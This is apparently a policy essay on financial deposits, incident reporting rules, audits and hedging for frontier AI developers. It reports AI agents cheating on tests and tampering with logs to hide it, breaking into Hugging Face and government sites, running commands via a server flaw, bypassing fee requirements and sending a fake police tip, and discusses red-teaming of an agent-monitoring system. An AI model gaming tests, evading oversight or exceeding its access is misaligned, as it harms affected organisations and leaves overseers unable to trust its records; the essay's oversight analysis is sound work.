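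The developer's logs are the best evidence, but an agent may be able to alter them. Liu reports that Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told the Senate that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide the cheating, including by interfering with logs. A contract that depends on logs should therefore require the developer to send a copy of each entry, as it is recorded, to a custodian whose systems the developer's agents can't reach. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers ask for a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim.

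### What a quiet decade proves

If disasters happen at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−λn). That chance falls to 5% when λn is about 3. So after n years without a disaster, one can be 95% confident only that

λ < 3 ÷ n

After ten years without a disaster, the 95% upper confidence limit on the disaster rate is 0.3 a year, or about one every three years. Lowering that limit to 0.01 a year would take 300 years without a disaster.

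Suppose one developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and another has a 0.1% chance. The riskier one has a 90% chance of getting through a decade without a disaster, and the safer one has a 99% chance. An observer who sees one of them go ten years without a disaster, with no idea at the start which one it is, should be only 52% confident that it is the safer one.

A $1 billion deposit can still encourage caution, because developers decide how careful to be before they know the outcome. Ignoring interest, the riskier developer expects to lose about $96 million of it over the decade and the safer one about $10 million. But a regulator who returns the money should not take the uneventful decade as evidence that the next model is safe.

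Watching more developers helps a little. Five developers over ten years provide 50 years of experience, which lowers the limit to 0.06 a year for each. This assumes that their risks are similar, independent and constant. Constant risk is especially doubtful when developers replace their models every few months. The limit also assumes that people would recognise every disaster as the work of AI. If they would recognise only half, the limit doubles.

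### Why a penalty rewards not looking

Developers may also have no incidents on record because they haven't looked for any. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July 2026 and halted its hacking tests that day when it saw signs that Claude might have reached the internet. The review began after OpenAI had admitted the Hugging Face break-in, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*.

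The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. It missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth, from January, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious. This is only partly reassuring, because a search that caught half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

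Anthropic published these results when it had no deposit to lose. Suppose instead that a developer finds an incident that would cost it $1 billion if it became known, and thinks there is a 30% chance that someone else will discover it. Reporting the incident costs $1 billion for certain, while hiding it costs $300 million on average. A developer that expects this choice may prefer not to search for incidents.

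The contract could encourage self-reporting by charging only $300 million for each incident a developer reports itself. This weakens deterrence less than it seems to, because a developer that planned to hide incidents would have expected to lose only $300 million for each one anyway. Victims would also find out sooner. Alternatively, the contract could keep the $1 billion penalty for reported incidents and charge $3.3 billion for hidden ones, but then the developer would have to deposit $3.3 billion.

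Better detection allows a higher penalty for everyone. If audits and whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery from 30% to 80%, self-reporters could pay $800 million and still have no reason to hide. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. At those rates, a $1 billion forfeit would bring a reward of at least $100 million. Employees would notice a reward that large, but it might also tempt someone to keep quiet about a small problem until it grew large enough to trigger the forfeit, so the contract should also pay for early warnings.

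Aviation has a separate reporting system for near misses. American pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Trout and colleagues propose a similar voluntary, anonymised database for AI, and compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. Developers might file anonymous reports because these cannot make a particular developer forfeit its deposit. The reports would still help insurers and regulators set the size of later deposits.

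### What the new laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, with a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's maximum is also $1 million per violation. In the example above, hiding an incident would save $700 million, and a $1 million fine would add $300,000 to the expected cost of hiding it. These laws can support a large financial stake, but their fines are far too small to offset the incentive it creates to hide incidents.

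Another gap is that California's deadline for critical safety incidents does not count the time before a developer notices one. Claude sent the Philadelphia tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and the police heard about it the following week. They called the delay unacceptable, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Anthropic would have met the deadline even if the tip had counted as a critical safety incident. It probably would not have counted, since California's definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. The definition does include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, so the OpenAI agents' interference with logs might qualify.

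A deposit contract could make the penalty grow with the time between the incident and the report, regardless of when the developer discovered the incident. Developers would then have a reason to search for incidents early.

The tip was one of several incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, and bypassed a token or fee requirement to reach data. Anthropic considered the effects minimal and withheld most of the organisations' names, partly at their request. Withholding the names protects organisations whose systems still have weaknesses, but it also prevents outsiders from asking them whether they agree about the effects. On the day the report appeared, the Trump administration said it now required AI companies to notify affected parties. It had previously relied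 on a "morally binding" safety pledge, which Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed as unenforceable (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

California also protects employees who report serious safety risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so. Illinois will be the first American state to require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

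An auditor could measure how well a developer finds its own incidents by planting fake ones in its logs. If the developer found all 60 planted incidents, the auditor could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% (3 ÷ 60) of incidents like those. Real agents that cover their tracks would be harder to catch. In one stress test of this general kind, staff from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses.

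### METR's review of Anthropic

An auditor may see evidence that it cannot publish. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

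METR had kept the right to disclose that material was missing and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but cannot judge it for themselves, and METR admits that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a real drawback of disclosure, and it will arise whenever the evidence about risk also shows how to speed up AI development. It doesn't arise in every review. When METR assessed the risk of rogue AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and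 OpenAI earlier in the year, it reported almost no redactions that mattered to its conclusions in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

METR also disagreed with part of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If $1 billion had depended on that threshold, a finding of "plausible" would not have settled who got the money. The contract would need to say whether the developer must prove that its models are below the threshold or the regulator must prove that they are above it. Putting the burden on the developer seems better, because the developer has the evidence.

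METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but the companies give it free access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It therefore has little financial reason to please them, though a company that disliked its findings could deny it access in the future. A deposit contract could prevent this by giving the auditor a right of access for the whole term. The contract could also let an arbitrator see the unredacted evidence in confidence, so that the developer's competitors don't see it and the decision doesn't depend solely on one auditor's report.

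### Whether the holder could still lose

Once everyone agrees that harm occurred, the penalty should fall on the person or company whose behaviour it was meant to influence. Suppose a founder has $100 million of shares that they are not allowed to sell for ten years. The table shows how three private deals would affect their wealth, ignoring interest.

| What the founder does | Wealth if the price holds | Wealth if the price falls 80% | Still at risk |
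|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100m | $20m | $80m |
| Pays a bank $5m to make up any fall below $90m | $95m | $85m | $10m |
| Borrows $60m with only the shares as security | $100m | $60m | $40m |
| Sells the shares' future value to a fund for $85m | $85m | $85m | None |

In every case the company's records still list the founder as the owner. The deal with the bank is a hedge. The loan works like a hedge because, if the shares become nearly worthless, the founder can keep the $60 million and let the lender take the shares. The founder remains exposed to the loss if the lender can also claim the founder's other property. The fund is an intermediary that can sell parts of its claim to investors whose names the company may never see.

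American law requires some hedging and pledging of shares to be disclosed. Directors and senior executives of listed companies must report trades in derivatives of their own company's shares, usually within two business days, and the company must disclose any shares they have pledged for loans. The company must also disclose whether it allows staff to hedge, but it doesn't have to forbid hedging. Most engineers and researchers don't have to report their trades, and most of these rules don't apply to a private company such as OpenAI.

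A contract can make holders forfeit the stake if they hedge it. British bankers must promise not to use hedging or insurance to undo the effect of their deferred bonuses. Someone must still discover the hedge, which is difficult if the other party to it is a private fund abroad. A law that made such hedges unenforceable would help, because a founder would not pay a bank $5 million for protection that the bank could refuse to provide.

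Indirect hedges are harder to stop. AI shares often fall together, so a founder could bet against a chipmaker instead of their own company. If the chipmaker's shares fell 40% when the founder's fell 80%, a $100 million bet against the chipmaker would recover half the loss on a $100 million stake. Banning every such bet would also prohibit some ordinary diversification, so requiring holders to report large bets to an independent custodian may be more sensible.

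A developer can avoid bearing the loss of a deposit by insuring it. The custodian can confirm that the $1 billion is in the account but not whether an insurer has promised to replace it. American clawback rules stop a listed company from paying for insurance that protects its executives against clawbacks, although executives may buy their own. A complete ban on insuring AI deposits might be a mistake if the insurer would inspect the developer and charge it more for carelessness. The contract could instead require the developer to leave a fifth of the deposit uninsured and disclose any policy covering the rest.

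Companies can also reorganise so that the part that owes money has little. In 2021 Johnson & Johnson moved its liability for claims that its talc caused cancer into a new subsidiary, which filed for bankruptcy within days. American courts rejected this and two later attempts to resolve the claims through a subsidiary's bankruptcy, but the first attempt alone delayed most of the lawsuits for well over a year. An AI developer might similarly move its models and staff into a new company and leave the liabilities with the old one. Cash held by an independent custodian would stay with the custodian. The contract should make whichever company controls the models liable for anything owed beyond that cash, and require the custodian's consent before the models change hands.
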